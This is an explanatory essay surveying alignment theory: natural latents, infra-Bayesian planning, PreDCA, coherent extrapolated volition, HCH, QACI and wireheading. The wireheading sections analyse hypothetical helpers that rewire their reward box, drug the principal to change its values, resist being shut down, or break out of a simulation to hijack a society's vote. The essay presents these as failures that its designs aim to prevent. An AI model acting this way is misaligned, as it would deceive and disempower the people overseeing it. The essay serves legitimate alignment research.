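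Ngo's distinction is useful because a helper that already wants to satisfy its principal doesn't have the alien's problem but can still have trouble with ghosts. Ngo also seems right that ordinary concepts are often easy to convey, since today's language models usually understand everyday requests as the speaker meant them. But a person and a system can mean different things by the same word. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a person's concept of a fusion generator may include safety features that the system's more abstract concept leaves out.

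### Natural latents

Two agents can make the same predictions about everything they observe and still explain those observations with completely different latent variables. But in practice people understand each other well, and children learn new words from so few examples that they must already have likely meanings in mind. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent's latent variable is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another agent's model.

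They consider two parts of the world, X_1 and X_2, that both agents can observe. A latent variable L is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X_1, X_2 | L) = P(X_1 | L) × P(X_2 | L). For an agent that knows L, either part gives no further information about the other.
- Redundancy: L = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) for some functions f_1 and f_2. Either part is enough by itself to determine L.

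The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions, at least approximately. An observer can learn it by measuring either of two well-separated regions, and once they know it, the motion of the molecules in one region gives them almost no information about those in the other. A full description of the molecules in the first region would meet the mediation condition but not the redundancy condition, because an observer couldn't work it out from the second region.

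Suppose that the principal and the helper give the same probabilities to every combination of X_1 and X_2, and that each uses a latent variable that meets the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the principal's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the helper's if and only if the principal's variable is natural.

When the conditions hold exactly and the principal's variable is natural, the helper's variable must determine it. Suppose instead that, given the helper's variable, the principal's variable had a 50% chance of being "hot" and a 50% chance of being "cold". By redundancy, X_1 and X_2 each determine which it is, so they must always agree. But X_1 and X_2 are independent given the helper's variable, so they would disagree half the time, which is a contradiction.

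Only natural variables have this guarantee. To see why, suppose the helper uses X_1 itself as its latent variable. This meets the mediation condition, since an agent that knows X_1 can learn nothing more about it from X_2. For the guarantee to hold, the principal's variable must then be a function of X_1. The helper could equally have used X_2, so the principal's variable must also be a function of X_2, which means it satisfies the redundancy condition.

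If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the experiment. The two batches almost always give the same answer unless the coin is very nearly fair. On average, one batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's answer, where 1 bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer. A helper that thinks about the bias can therefore nearly always recover the answer for a principal that thinks only about which side is more common.

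### What the theorem leaves open

A natural latent doesn't always exist. Suppose poor sleep and low mood go together in 90% of people, but all four combinations occur. A variable that each symptom alone determined exactly would have to take the same value in all four cases, so it could not explain why the symptoms go together. If depression is a loose cluster of symptoms like these, the theorem may not apply to it. Larger groups of observations can help. A single roll of a die reveals little about its bias, but Wentworth and Lorell note that 500 rolls give a good estimate, and another 500 give nearly the same one. Two large sets of observations of the same patient might likewise give similar estimates of how depressed the patient is.

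Even when a natural latent exists, the agents have to discover which words refer to it. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) says that research in this area has too few worked examples and connects its mathematics too loosely to real concepts. The theory also had a gap. An earlier definition allowed natural latents to contain random noise of their own. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever such a latent exists, one of the stricter kind in their paper does too, but they later reported a fatal flaw in the proof in their companion post to *Natural Latents*. They announced a new proof in 2026.

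A related theory by Sam Eisenstat, which Demski introduced to a wider audience in *Condensation* (2025), deals with many latent variables at once. It favours models that attach each piece of information only to the observations it helps to explain. For example, one variable might describe what all trees have in common and another what is particular to oaks. If two agents have models that meet this standard perfectly, each agent's variable for a group of observations is a function of the other agent's variables for that group and for any larger group containing it.

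The theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the two parts of the world that define the variable, though they may disagree about other things. This is a serious restriction for a helper, because it means the theorem resolves Wentworth's dilemma only where the principal's model already predicts well. The theorem also shows that a function from the helper's variable to the principal's exists, but not that the helper can compute it before it has to act.

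Even the mood of nonexistent ghosts may qualify as a natural latent. Suppose a principal believes that happy ghosts cause good harvests and high rivers, and that unhappy ghosts cause poor harvests and low rivers. The helper makes the same predictions but explains them by rainfall. If the harvest and the river each reveal the ghosts' mood, and are independent given that mood, then the mood is a natural latent and the helper can translate "the ghosts are happy" as "there was plenty of rain". A helper could then satisfy the translated preference by making it rain, but a principal who wanted to please its ancestors might not care about the rain.

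## Infra-Bayesian models: planning with a deliberately incomplete description of the world

A helper can reliably translate its principal's wishes only where both of them predict the world well, and neither can hold a model that is right about everything. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents with such limited models. Each of the agent's hypotheses specifies some features of the world and leaves the rest open. The agent then plans for the worst case that each hypothesis allows.

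### When the true world is missing from the prior

Bayesian learning works best if the agent's prior includes the true world, because evidence then gradually eliminates the alternatives. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, argues that a realistic agent can't count on having such a prior. It has to find good actions under each of its hypotheses, which usually requires simulating them, and it can't simulate a world that contains itself. Even AIXI has no correct hypothesis about a world with another AIXI in it, because it considers only computable hypotheses and AIXI is uncomputable. Learning theorists call such situations nonrealizable. Kosoy explains in a 2022 AXRP interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, that infra-Bayesianism was a response to this problem.

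An incomplete hypothesis can be true even if every complete one the agent can handle is false. For example, a helper may be unable to predict exactly when the buses to its principal's house will come, but still correctly believe that one comes at least every 20 minutes. If it allows 20 minutes for the wait, it will catch a bus in time, whatever determines the timetable.

Formally, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set K of probability distributions. The value of an action a is its lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set:

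V(a) = min_{P in K} Σ_w P(w | a) × U(w)

The agent chooses the action with the highest V. If the true distribution is in K, the action's true expected utility is at least V(a). An agent with several such hypotheses weights each one's worst case by its credence in that hypothesis.

Suppose a helper has to take medicine across a river that may be low or high. It can wade across if the river is low, take a ferry if the river is high, or use a distant bridge and arrive late. Its only hypothesis is that the probability of low water is between 0.3 and 0.7.

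| Route | Utility if low | Utility if high | Worst-case expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wade | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Ferry | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Bridge | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The infra-Bayesian helper takes the bridge, which no helper maximizing expected utility under a single prior would choose. If the helper assigned probability p to low water, the expected value of wading would be 10p and that of the ferry 10(1 − p), and at least one of these is always 5 or more.

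The helper could do even better by tossing a coin to choose between wading and the ferry. The coin toss has an expected value of 5 whatever the probability of low water, as long as the water level doesn't depend on the coin. Kosoy describes such choices as a game against an imaginary opponent, "Murphy", who picks the worst distribution in the set. In her view, infra-Bayesianism therefore extends expected utility theory instead of abandoning it.

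Planning for the worst case can lower the average result. If low and high water are in fact equally likely, a helper that takes the bridge gets 1 less on average than it would by wading or taking the ferry. With a narrower range of probabilities, such as 0.45 to 0.55, wading and the ferry would each have a worst-case value of 4.5, and the helper would not take the bridge. The theory describes how to act on a range of probabilities, but too wide a range makes the helper overly cautious, and narrowing it too much may exclude the true probability.

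### Rewards attached to a coarse model

Worst-case planning still requires a utility function, and the principal may care about latent variables that neither agent observes. One could replace the utility of a world with its expected utility given everything the agent observes, but that expectation may be uncomputable, as Kosoy's button example showed. Kosoy instead proposes attaching the rewards to a coarse model of the world and requiring every detailed hypothesis to fit it.

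The coarse model, which she calls the ontological model, has a set of states, a starting state and a reward for each state. For each state and action, it gives a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. A detailed hypothesis has its own states and an interpretation map ι, which assigns a coarse state to each detailed one. The map must take the hypothesis's starting state to the coarse starting state, and the hypothesis's predictions, once translated, must be among those the coarse model allows. The reward in a detailed state s is then

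r(s) = r_coarse(ι(s))

Suppose a principal wants an ill patient to be well tomorrow, but can observe only a thermometer. The principal's coarse model has two states, "well" with reward 1 and "ill" with reward 0. An ill patient's chance of being well tomorrow is between 0.2 and 0.9 with antibiotics, and between 0.1 and 0.5 without them. The model doesn't specify what happens to patients who are already well, or what the thermometer shows. An agent with only this model would give antibiotics, because they raise the worst-case chance of recovery from 0.1 to 0.2.

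A more detailed account distinguishes two kinds of infection:

| Detailed state | Coarse state | Reward | Chance of health tomorrow with antibiotics | Chance without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | well | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bacterial infection | ill | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Viral infection | ill | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

One hypothesis is that the patient starts with a viral infection. The map translates "viral infection" as "ill", which matches the coarse starting state. Under this hypothesis, antibiotics lead to "healthy" with probability 0.2 and "viral infection" with probability 0.8, which translate to 0.2 for "well" and 0.8 for "ill". The coarse model allows these probabilities, and it also allows the hypothesis's other predictions. The hypothesis that the patient starts with a bacterial infection passes the same checks.

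The principal's wish now has a meaning under both hypotheses, though the principal never assigned a reward to viruses. If the helper has a credence of 0.1 in the bacterial hypothesis, giving antibiotics is worth 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. Withholding them is worth 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.46, so the helper withholds them.

Unlike de Blanc's agent, Kosoy's doesn't have to translate its goal after it changes its theory of the world, because each hypothesis includes a translation from the start. But the coarse model can never change, so it has to be incomplete enough to be consistent with whatever the agent may discover. If the principal's model had given antibiotics a success rate of exactly 0.4, it would have excluded both detailed hypotheses. The coarse model therefore needs sets of distributions even when the detailed hypotheses are ordinary Bayesian ones.

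The model doesn't settle how to treat ghosts that never affect anything observable. If the coarse model contains them, the same physical theory can have one interpretation map that makes them always happy and another that makes them always miserable. No evidence could favour either map, so the helper would have to rely on the prior. Kosoy leaves open what an agent can be guaranteed to learn when hypotheses differ only in ways it can't observe.

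### How a helper can do better with the same prior

Like Demski, Kosoy wants the helper to use the principal's prior as well as its utilities. She asks how the helper could then do better than the principal, since the helper can infer a prior and utilities from the principal's behaviour only if the principal already acts nearly optimally according to them.

She answers that the principal acts nearly optimally only given what it can observe and do. In the medical example, suppose both agents have a credence of 0.1 in a bacterial infection, but only the helper has a laboratory test that always identifies the infection. The principal would withhold antibiotics and expect 0.46. The helper would give them only if the test showed bacteria, and expect 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54.

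This explains how better instruments help, but we also expect a good helper to be more intelligent. Kosoy treats extra intelligence as another instrument, in a framework called Turing reinforcement learning. The agent has access to a programmable computer, so some of its actions start programs and some of its observations are their outputs. In the earlier two-plan example, a helper that can run the program first expects 7.6, before any deduction for the run, while a principal with the same credence but no computer expects only 4.

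Unlike the standard theory, the framework also explains why running the program is worthwhile. The agent can be uncertain about what output will appear on a screen, just as it can be uncertain about a thermometer reading. The computer also gives the agent more hypotheses, since a hypothesis can refer to program outputs that the agent could not work out unaided. But a program doesn't help if it is still running when the agent has to act.

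Kosoy has since extended this idea to what she calls metacognitive agents, partly to deal with irreversible mistakes. She gives the example of an agent with two actions, one that leads to a reward of −1 forever and one that leads to +1 forever. If the agent doesn't know which is which, it can't learn by trying them.

In one version of her proposal, the agent consists of a Learner, a Simulator and a Controller. The Learner runs thought experiments on the Simulator, without any contact with the outside world, and then writes a program for the Controller, which acts in the world. As long as running the thought experiments does no harm in itself, the agent can repeat them freely and so learn which plans are best according to its prior. But if the two actions are equally likely to be the good one under that prior, no amount of thought will show which one is.

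### Which programs the world runs

The helper described so far is still like Alexei playing his video game, with a clear boundary between itself and its surroundings. Kosoy and Appel (2021) remove this boundary in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*.

They argue that an agent like AIXI gives its own point of view too much importance. Its hypotheses describe what it will observe, and "every pixel of the camera is black" is a very simple description of an observation. A hypothesis in which the world behaves quite differently after that observation is therefore only slightly more complicated than one in which nothing changes. As a result, the agent may give serious weight to the possibility that throwing a towel over its camera will change the laws of physics. A physicist would find a law that mentioned a camera highly contrived, because a camera is a complicated object of no special importance.

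In Kosoy and Appel's theory, a hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical state of the world and the outputs of programs, including the agent's own program. An operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the world is running. Roughly, the world runs a program if the physical state would have been different had the program's output been different.

Suppose a lamp lights with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 1, and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0. Both cases give a lit lamp a probability of at least 0.2 and a dark one at least 0.1, so they overlap by 0.3. The program's output makes no difference in this overlap, so the probability that the world is not running the program is at most 0.3.

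This test doesn't work with ordinary probabilities. If the agent is certain that 2 + 2 = 4, it has nothing to compare with the actual output, and the transform treats the world as always running the calculation. The agent has to leave the output unspecified, like the probability of low water in the river example.

Utility depends on which programs the world runs and what they output. For an agent that wants diamonds, the relevant programs simulate some theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definition. The agent can adopt a new theory and still ask whether the world runs those simulations. Kosoy and Appel suggest that human preferences work similarly but depend on a "theory of people" in our brains. This helps with translating preferences between agents. The principal's utilities don't refer to its own senses or actions, so a helper with different senses and actions can use those utilities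 unchanged.

### PreDCA

Kosoy used this theory to develop a proposal for finding and helping the principal. She first called it PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), then renamed it Physicalist Superimitation, and later Computational Superimitation.

The helper first looks for its precursors, which are agents that could have prevented it from running by acting differently, such as the people who switched it on. It then decides which precursors are its principals, infers their utilities and acts on them. Nobody has to tell the helper who its principals are or what they prefer.

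To infer utilities, the helper looks for a simple goal that the principal pursues well. Kosoy and Appel measure how well an agent pursues a goal by the probability that a randomly chosen policy would do at least as well. The score for a utility function U, in bits, is then

score(U) = −log₂ Pr(a random policy does at least as well by U) − K(U)

where K(U) is the length of the shortest program that computes U. Suppose "wants coffee" takes 20 bits to describe, and one random policy in 2^50 would get coffee as effectively as the principal does. The score is 50 − 20 = 30. If "wants to be in the kitchen" takes 15 bits, and one policy in 2^25 would do as well, it scores only 10.

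One objection is that the helper could choose the useless goal "do exactly what this principal does". Suppose this goal takes 1,000 bits to describe and the principal's behaviour consists of 2,000 yes-or-no choices. If every policy is equally likely, only one in 2^2000 matches, so the goal scores 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000, which is higher than the coffee goal's score. Kosoy and Appel prefer to choose random policies in a way that favours simple ones, which avoids this problem. A 1,000-bit program that behaves like the principal then has a probability of roughly 2^(−1000), so the useless goal scores about 0.

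But favouring simple policies causes another problem, because a short program can search every possible plan for the best way to get coffee, even if the search would take longer than the age of the universe. If the search routine takes 20 bits in addition to the goal, the program's probability is about 2^(−40), which limits the score for coffee to 20, however skilled the principal is. A reader raised this difficulty about a related measure in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. Kosoy agreed and replied that a realistic measure would have to account for running time as well as length.

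*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* raises doubts about the result even if the formula works. People's biases may be so numerous and systematic that the helper can't separate what people really want from the quirks of their civilisation, and mistaking a quirk for a value could have terrible consequences. The plan also depends on every step working, including the bridge transform, its method for finding out which programs are running. The bridge transform can show that the world must be running a program, but never that it isn't, because a closer look might always reveal more programs.

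### Nothing can be worse than nothing

Because of this limit, an agent that plans for the worst has to assume that a harmful program is running if it might be, and so gains nothing by preventing it. Kosoy and Appel therefore require utilities to obey a monotonicity principle, under which running more programs is never worse, as long as the outputs of programs stay the same.

Kosoy illustrates the principle with an agent that cares only about its experiences of a red room and a green room. Under the principle, having both experiences must be the best outcome and having neither must be the worst, even if the agent hates the red room. The destruction of everything must likewise be the worst outcome, and creating a separate world full of misery can never make things worse. A principal who wanted any existing ghosts to be happy, but did not mind if there were none, would violate the principle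 because it would prefer no ghosts to miserable ones.

Most people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel offer four responses, beginning with the one they find most plausible:

- The principle applies to perfect physicalists, and humans may not be such agents.
- Something may be wrong with the theory, although the simplest repair makes it behave badly when the agent moves to a more detailed description of the world.
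- An agent can never be sure that death is the end, so it may rank death above the worst outcome because it gives some credence to an afterlife.
- People should accept the principle, however strange it seems.

They also argue that a helper that obeyed the principle would usually serve its principal well. It would go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse, but it would face that choice only after a great deal had already gone wrong. It could also go wrong by creating several separate worlds, some good and some bad, though it would usually have no reason to. They add that they may have overlooked other failures. Their assessment seems too relaxed for a helper whose principal cares a lot about preventing suffering, since the principle treats the absence of suffering as no improvement.

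In a review written about a year later, Kosoy called monotonicity the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution she knew required accepting something strange. She has since proposed a version without monotonicity, in which a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason it must. An agent in this version can prefer an empty world to a miserable one, but it still can't become confident from experience that a program isn't running. She has also renamed the theory formal computational realism.

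### Computing cost and recent work

The exact theory requires far more computation than any helper could do. Five programs with yes-or-no outputs have 32 possible combinations of outputs, and the bridge transform works with sets of these combinations. There are more than four billion such sets. Kosoy and Appel say that developing a version for agents with limited resources might first require working out how hard the transform is to compute.

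Learning can also be slow in very simple worlds. Kosoy's example is an agent that gets a reward only after entering a secret string of 0s and 1s. A 40-digit string is easy to describe, but there are about a trillion of them, and the agent may have to try most of them. Efficient methods exist for some restricted kinds of world, such as those with few states, but she considers all of these restrictions serious shortcomings.

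Recent work has focused on what agents with incomplete hypotheses can learn. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (April 2025) studies models that assign a set of probability distributions to each decision, and bounds how much an agent loses while it learns which model is right. Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (June 2025) studies a learner that may give several answers at once. A theory of how an agent can help a principal would need results of this kind, though neither paper addresses that problem.

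In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal that had raised no money by March 2026, Kosoy describes her research group, CORAL, as a team of two that wanted to hire a third. Besides metacognitive agents, they were studying how learners can exploit the way complex patterns are built from simpler ones, and how several agents can reason about one another. The proposal still lists Physicalist Superimitation as a candidate method for making AI systems act on their users' values. Kosoy has said she hopes to build such a system eventually. She would first want the theory to be much more developed and its assumptions tested on small models, and she would go ahead only if other projects were about to build a dangerous system and refused to pause.

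## Preferences defined by an idealised judgement the helper cannot run

A helper can infer a principal's goals from what the principal pursues well, but only for things the principal is able to pursue. A capable helper will often face choices that its principal could not weigh, such as which of two designs to use for a country's water supply. Several theorists therefore define the principal's preferences by what it would conclude with more knowledge, time or help. Nobody could carry out the reasoning these definitions describe, so the helper has to act on a guess about the result.

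### Plans that only look good

Demski calls this the amplified values problem in his commentary on *The Pointers Problem*. It is hard to say what a more precise evaluation of people's values would be, even if we agree that their own evaluations are imprecise.

Even a perfect model of the principal's present judgement would not be enough for the helper to choose good plans reliably. Suppose the principal judges plans by a ten-page summary. One plan in a million is a disaster with a flawless summary, one in ten million is excellent with a flawless summary, and no other plans have flawless summaries. If the helper searches billions of plans and picks one whose summary is flawless, the chance that it has picked a disaster is 10 in 11. The principal's judgement may be quite reliable for ordinary plans, but a search that large will probably turn up the rare plans that the principal misjudges.

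Demski asks that any proposal for amplifying values define amplification in the abstract and offer a practical way to achieve it. The three proposals below focus on the definition.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for A but his volition is for B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. The idea also covers changes in Fred himself. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says that Steve is a danger to others. If Fred hopes to outgrow hatred, and would be horrified by the killing once he had, his volition does not include killing Steve.

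Yudkowsky proposes that an AI system act on the extrapolated volition of humankind, meaning what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. The system would act only where these volitions agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* contrasts being turned into paperclips, which nearly everyone would oppose after any amount of reflection, with pizza toppings, on which people might never agree. The system should prevent people from being turned into paperclips but not intervene over pizza toppings.

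With a single principal, the computation that fixes the utility takes in a description of the principal's brain and everything the helper knows, and gives out a prediction of what the principal would want. Yudkowsky calls this procedure the dynamic. He does not specify how it works, so he has described a target without defining a function. He does name three things that can go wrong with an extrapolation:

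- Spread, when the result is unpredictable. The principal might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle, when the result contradicts itself. The principal might want a banana only if it doesn't get one.
- Distance, when the present principal would find the result hard to accept or even to understand.

Yudkowsky would more readily use a distant extrapolation of our wishes to forbid actions than to require them. If our remote future selves had an 80% chance of treasuring cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that would be a good reason not to destroy the world's cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill our lives with them. When the extrapolation is too unpredictable ("spread") or self-contradictory ("muddle"), the system should leave the problem pending, ask a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

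The procedure can still work when preferences are inconsistent. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could work out what this person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If the answer depended on how the helper explained this, the helper could let the person choose from all three toppings at once, and focus on making sure the pizza isn't poisoned.

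People who disagree about what is right might still agree on a way to settle it. Arbital compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but would both accept a machine that works it out from the evidence. The comparison requires a question that a machine can compute, and phrases like "knew more" are not yet precise enough for that. Arbital acknowledges that such phrases are complicated and may already presuppose values. The definition also contains a loop, because the system's output changes the future and the dynamic uses the future to determine what people will regret. In 2004 Yudkowsky was still working on how to stop this from becoming an infinite recursion.

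### A tree of consultations

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, proposed a more exact definition in 2016. Imagine that the principal has a machine that answers any question just as the principal would answer it, if the principal had the machine. The principal can consult a copy of itself, which can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "humans consulting HCH". If H(q, A) is the principal's answer to question q when it can put further questions to A, then HCH is an A for which

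A(q) = H(q, A)

for every question q. To turn this into a utility function, we can let U(w) be the answer to "how good is world w, from 0 to 100?" No copy has to take in a whole world. The first could ask separate copies how the water supply affects health, farms and rivers, and each of those could divide its question again.

The equation doesn't always have exactly one solution. If the principal forwarded every question and repeated the reply, any set of answers would satisfy it. A solution could also be malign. A text might be so persuasive that anyone who received it as an answer would give it as their own answer, and a machine that always returned this text would fit the definition.

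A limit on depth removes the ambiguity. Let A_0 be the principal without help, and let A_(n+1)(q) = H(q, A_n), so that each level is fixed by the one below. If every copy has a day to think and can ask ten questions, a tree with ten levels contains about 1.1 billion copies and three million years of thought. An optimistic guess is that such a tree could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity. But a day is too short for any one copy to become fluent in calculus, so the tree's success depends on whether hard problems can be divided into parts that people can solve without years of training.

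Iterated amplification is a practical counterpart that approximates the tree one level at a time, by training a system to predict what the principal would say with help from the system's previous version. The principal still has to divide problems safely. Demski and Garrabrant point out that someone with so many copies could easily use them for a brute-force search, which might return a plan that only looks good.

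### A question sent into the past

Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson try to write down the entire definition as mathematics. Their proposal, QACI, is short for "question-answer counterfactual interval". A person at a computer receives a file containing a question and some time later saves a file containing an answer. The definition asks what the second file would have contained if the first had contained a different question. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, fix the result in five steps:

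1. Consider every universe that a program could generate, with more weight on simpler ones.
2. Find the places in these universes that contain two very large bodies of data, one recorded before the question and one after it. The data could include the plan itself, the helper's code and much of the internet, so that hardly anywhere except our world would match.
3. Find programs that can separate the question file from the rest of that world and put it back with different contents of the same length. Simple and fast programs count for more.
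4. Insert a new question, such as "return a good scoring of actions", let the universe run on from there and find the answer file.
5. Read the answer as a formula that scores each of the helper's possible actions, and combine the scores from all the universes and programs.

The helper then looks for an action with a high combined score. The person's answer must include a signature, a long string that takes a great deal of computation to produce, so that a program that supposedly finds the answer can't invent one. Another safeguard favours the matching moments closest in time, in case somebody elsewhere copies the question file to be mistaken for the original.

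Most programs that separate the file correctly in one world would return meaningless results in another. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, which presents an earlier version, rests on the hope that the right cases produce enough signal to stand out from this noise. Nobody can check this by running the procedure, because it sums over infinitely many universes.

Unlike the other two definitions, QACI scores actions rather than assigning utilities to worlds. The person in the interval, or some formula they devise, therefore has to settle how actions lead to outcomes as well as which outcomes are good. Leake and Persson considered asking for a utility function but saw no advantage in it.

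The interval also ends before anyone switches on the helper, so nothing the helper does can influence the person during that interval. This timing is meant to avoid a difficulty that affects every proposal in which something outside the helper determines what is good.

### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

Suppose a box observes the world and outputs a number that measures how well the principal's preferences are satisfied. If the helper did its job, the box would output 7. The helper could instead rewire the box to output 10 and do nothing else, an outcome the unmodified box would score at 0.

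A reward maximiser predicts what the box will output and tries to make that number large, so it rewires the box. This is called wireheading. Punishing the helper for tampering doesn't remove the incentive, because the punishment is also an output of the box, and the helper can alter it.

An observation-utility maximiser, a design by Daniel Dewey, uses the same box differently. It imagines the future each plan would lead to and scores that future with the box as it is now. Rewiring gets 0 and the job gets 7, so this helper does its job. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) similarly conclude that an agent's ability to change its own goals is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of such changes and judges the future by its current utility function.

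Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading because a change of design solves it. But it requires a box that already contains the right utility function. Dewey also had a rule for a helper that is still learning, which *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates with a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich and can fly to their home or their workplace. In symbols, the rule is

EU(a) = Σ_h P(h | a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

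Here h is a complete history of what the helper does and observes, and P(U | h) is the credence the helper would give to the utility function U after that history. The drone should fly to the office if the histories in which it does so also contain good evidence that the person is there.

P(U | h) is dangerous because the helper's actions influence the evidence. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about getting more of the drug. Suppose that without it the principal wants good health, and the helper can achieve a utility of 6. With it the principal wants only the drug, and the helper can achieve 10. If the helper infers the principal's utilities from the principal's later behaviour, following the rule means administering the drug. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading, where the helper alters the principal rather than its own box.

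One option is for the helper to serve the principal only as it is now. If the principal doesn't want the drug today, the helper won't administer it today. The helper's goal then changes whenever the principal does, which can make its actions inconsistent over time, but Demski notes that they are only as inconsistent as the principal. Another option is to serve the principal as it was when it switched the helper on. That goal is stable, but the helper might manipulate the principal's later selves, or stop them from shutting it down, to get what the earlier self wanted. A third option is for the helper to do at each moment whatever HCH would tell it to do.

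### A helper inside its own utility function

Defining preferences by an idealised judgement seems to turn the hard problem back into the easy one, because that judgement is a fixed mathematical fact. A drug that alters the principal can't alter what the principal would have concluded under ideal conditions. The helper could therefore score every plan by that judgement.

In a 2017 essay, *An Agent Embedded in Its Own Utility Function*, Demski shows why this may fail. The box is too slow to run, so the helper has to estimate its output, and the helper's own choices may be evidence about that output.

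His example is an AI system that wants to do what an ideal society would decide is best after long deliberation. The system can't simulate the society, so it reasons about what the society would do. Suppose the members of this society work out that they exist only in a thought experiment about how to run the real world. They build a simulation of the real world to understand it better, and the simulation includes an exact copy of the AI system. Suppose also that the copy can escape the simulation and take control of the society's decisions.

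To illustrate the problem, suppose the helper has a credence of 0.8 that the society, left alone, would want a disease eradicated, and 0.2 that it would want everything left as it is. Working on the disease is worth 6 if the society wants it eradicated, doing nothing is worth 10 if the society wants everything left as it is, and each is worth 0 otherwise. Working on the disease then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 and doing nothing has 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the helper should work on the disease.

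But the helper could adopt this policy: "If I am in the society's simulation, break out and make the society vote to leave everything as it is. If I am in the real world, do nothing." The copy runs the same program, so it adopts the policy if the helper does. Supposing it does, the helper is certain that the society votes for doing nothing, and the policy is worth 10. The helper has changed its utility function without doing anything in the real world.

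This couldn't happen to a helper that could run the box, because it would already know how the society votes. The helper's choice appears to have influence because the helper is logically uncertain. The same problem could arise in QACI. Although the interval is in the past, the person in it might decide to simulate the helper if they received a different question.

### Ignoring one's own influence

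Demski proposes that the helper ignore any influence its actions have on its estimate of its utility function and count only their effects in the real world. He prefers this to trying to make sure that the ideal society never builds the simulation, which would rely on assumptions about what people do in a thought experiment. In the example, the helper keeps its credences at 0.8 and 0.2 whichever policy it considers. The policy of breaking out then has a value of 2, and the helper works on the disease.

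Demski notices that this resembles causal decision theory, the version of the standard rule that counts only what an action would cause. The helper's choice matches the copy's because the same program produces both, not because one causes the other. The rival version, which treats the choice as evidence about the vote, gives the hijacking its value of 10.

But causal decision theory has a well-known drawback. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, a causal agent defects because its choice doesn't cause the copy's choice, and both do worse than if they had cooperated. A helper that wants to cooperate with its copies but leave its utility function alone would have to take the match between their choices into account when deciding whether to cooperate, but ignore it where its utility function is concerned.

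The remedy also has to let the helper keep learning. In the two-plan example, running the program was worthwhile because it changed the helper's estimate of the utility, so a helper that ignored every such change would never run it. A plausible way to separate learning from hijacking is to check whether an action is expected to change the helper's credence on average. Finding out what the society wants would move the credence in "leave everything as it is" to 1 with probability 0.2 and to 0 with probability 0.8, so the average stays at 0.2. Hijacking the society would always move the credence to 1, which raises the average to 1.

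If the definition of ideal conditions excludes interference, a helper devoted to the society's free decision would have no wish to hijack it, since a hijacked vote wouldn't be free. But the society might have good reasons to simulate the helper and learn from it, so the definition can't exclude all influence, and somebody would have to say which kinds count as interference.

Demski returned to this question in 2021 as "the very hard problem of wireheading", in which nothing can rule out manipulation. He observes that a helper that serves only the present principal would face this problem if it had a time machine, because it could go back and change what the present principal wants. A reader suggested another form of Demski's earlier remedy, in which the helper reads the principal's values off the present state of the world before it considers any action. No plan, even one involving a time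 machine, would then change the values that the helper uses to judge it.

The best proposal Demski knew of, which he thinks came from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, is for the helper to delete the manipulative pathways from its model of the world before it decides. Demski doesn't know how a helper would tell which pathways are manipulative. He also worries that the result depends heavily on the prior. For example, if people adopted whatever values the helper suggested, a helper that ignored this influence would serve a mixture of all the values it might have suggested, weighted by how likely it thought it was to suggest each one.

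A model with deleted pathways may also be badly wrong about the world. Suppose Sally and Ben are in the same room and equally easy to persuade. The helper is told not to manipulate Sally, so it plans as if its words had no effect on her. It may then prepare for Ben to be convinced and Sally not, when both will react the same way, and its plan may make no sense. Demski suspects that no perfect solution exists, though he would like one that isn't a hack.

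### Debates with a weak judge

A helper that can't run the idealised judgement may still be able to defend a claim about its result. Armstrong has suggested that any sufficiently bad plan has a describable fault that would make a person reject the plan on hearing of it. If he is right, a principal can avoid disasters without three million years of thought, as long as somebody finds and describes the fault.

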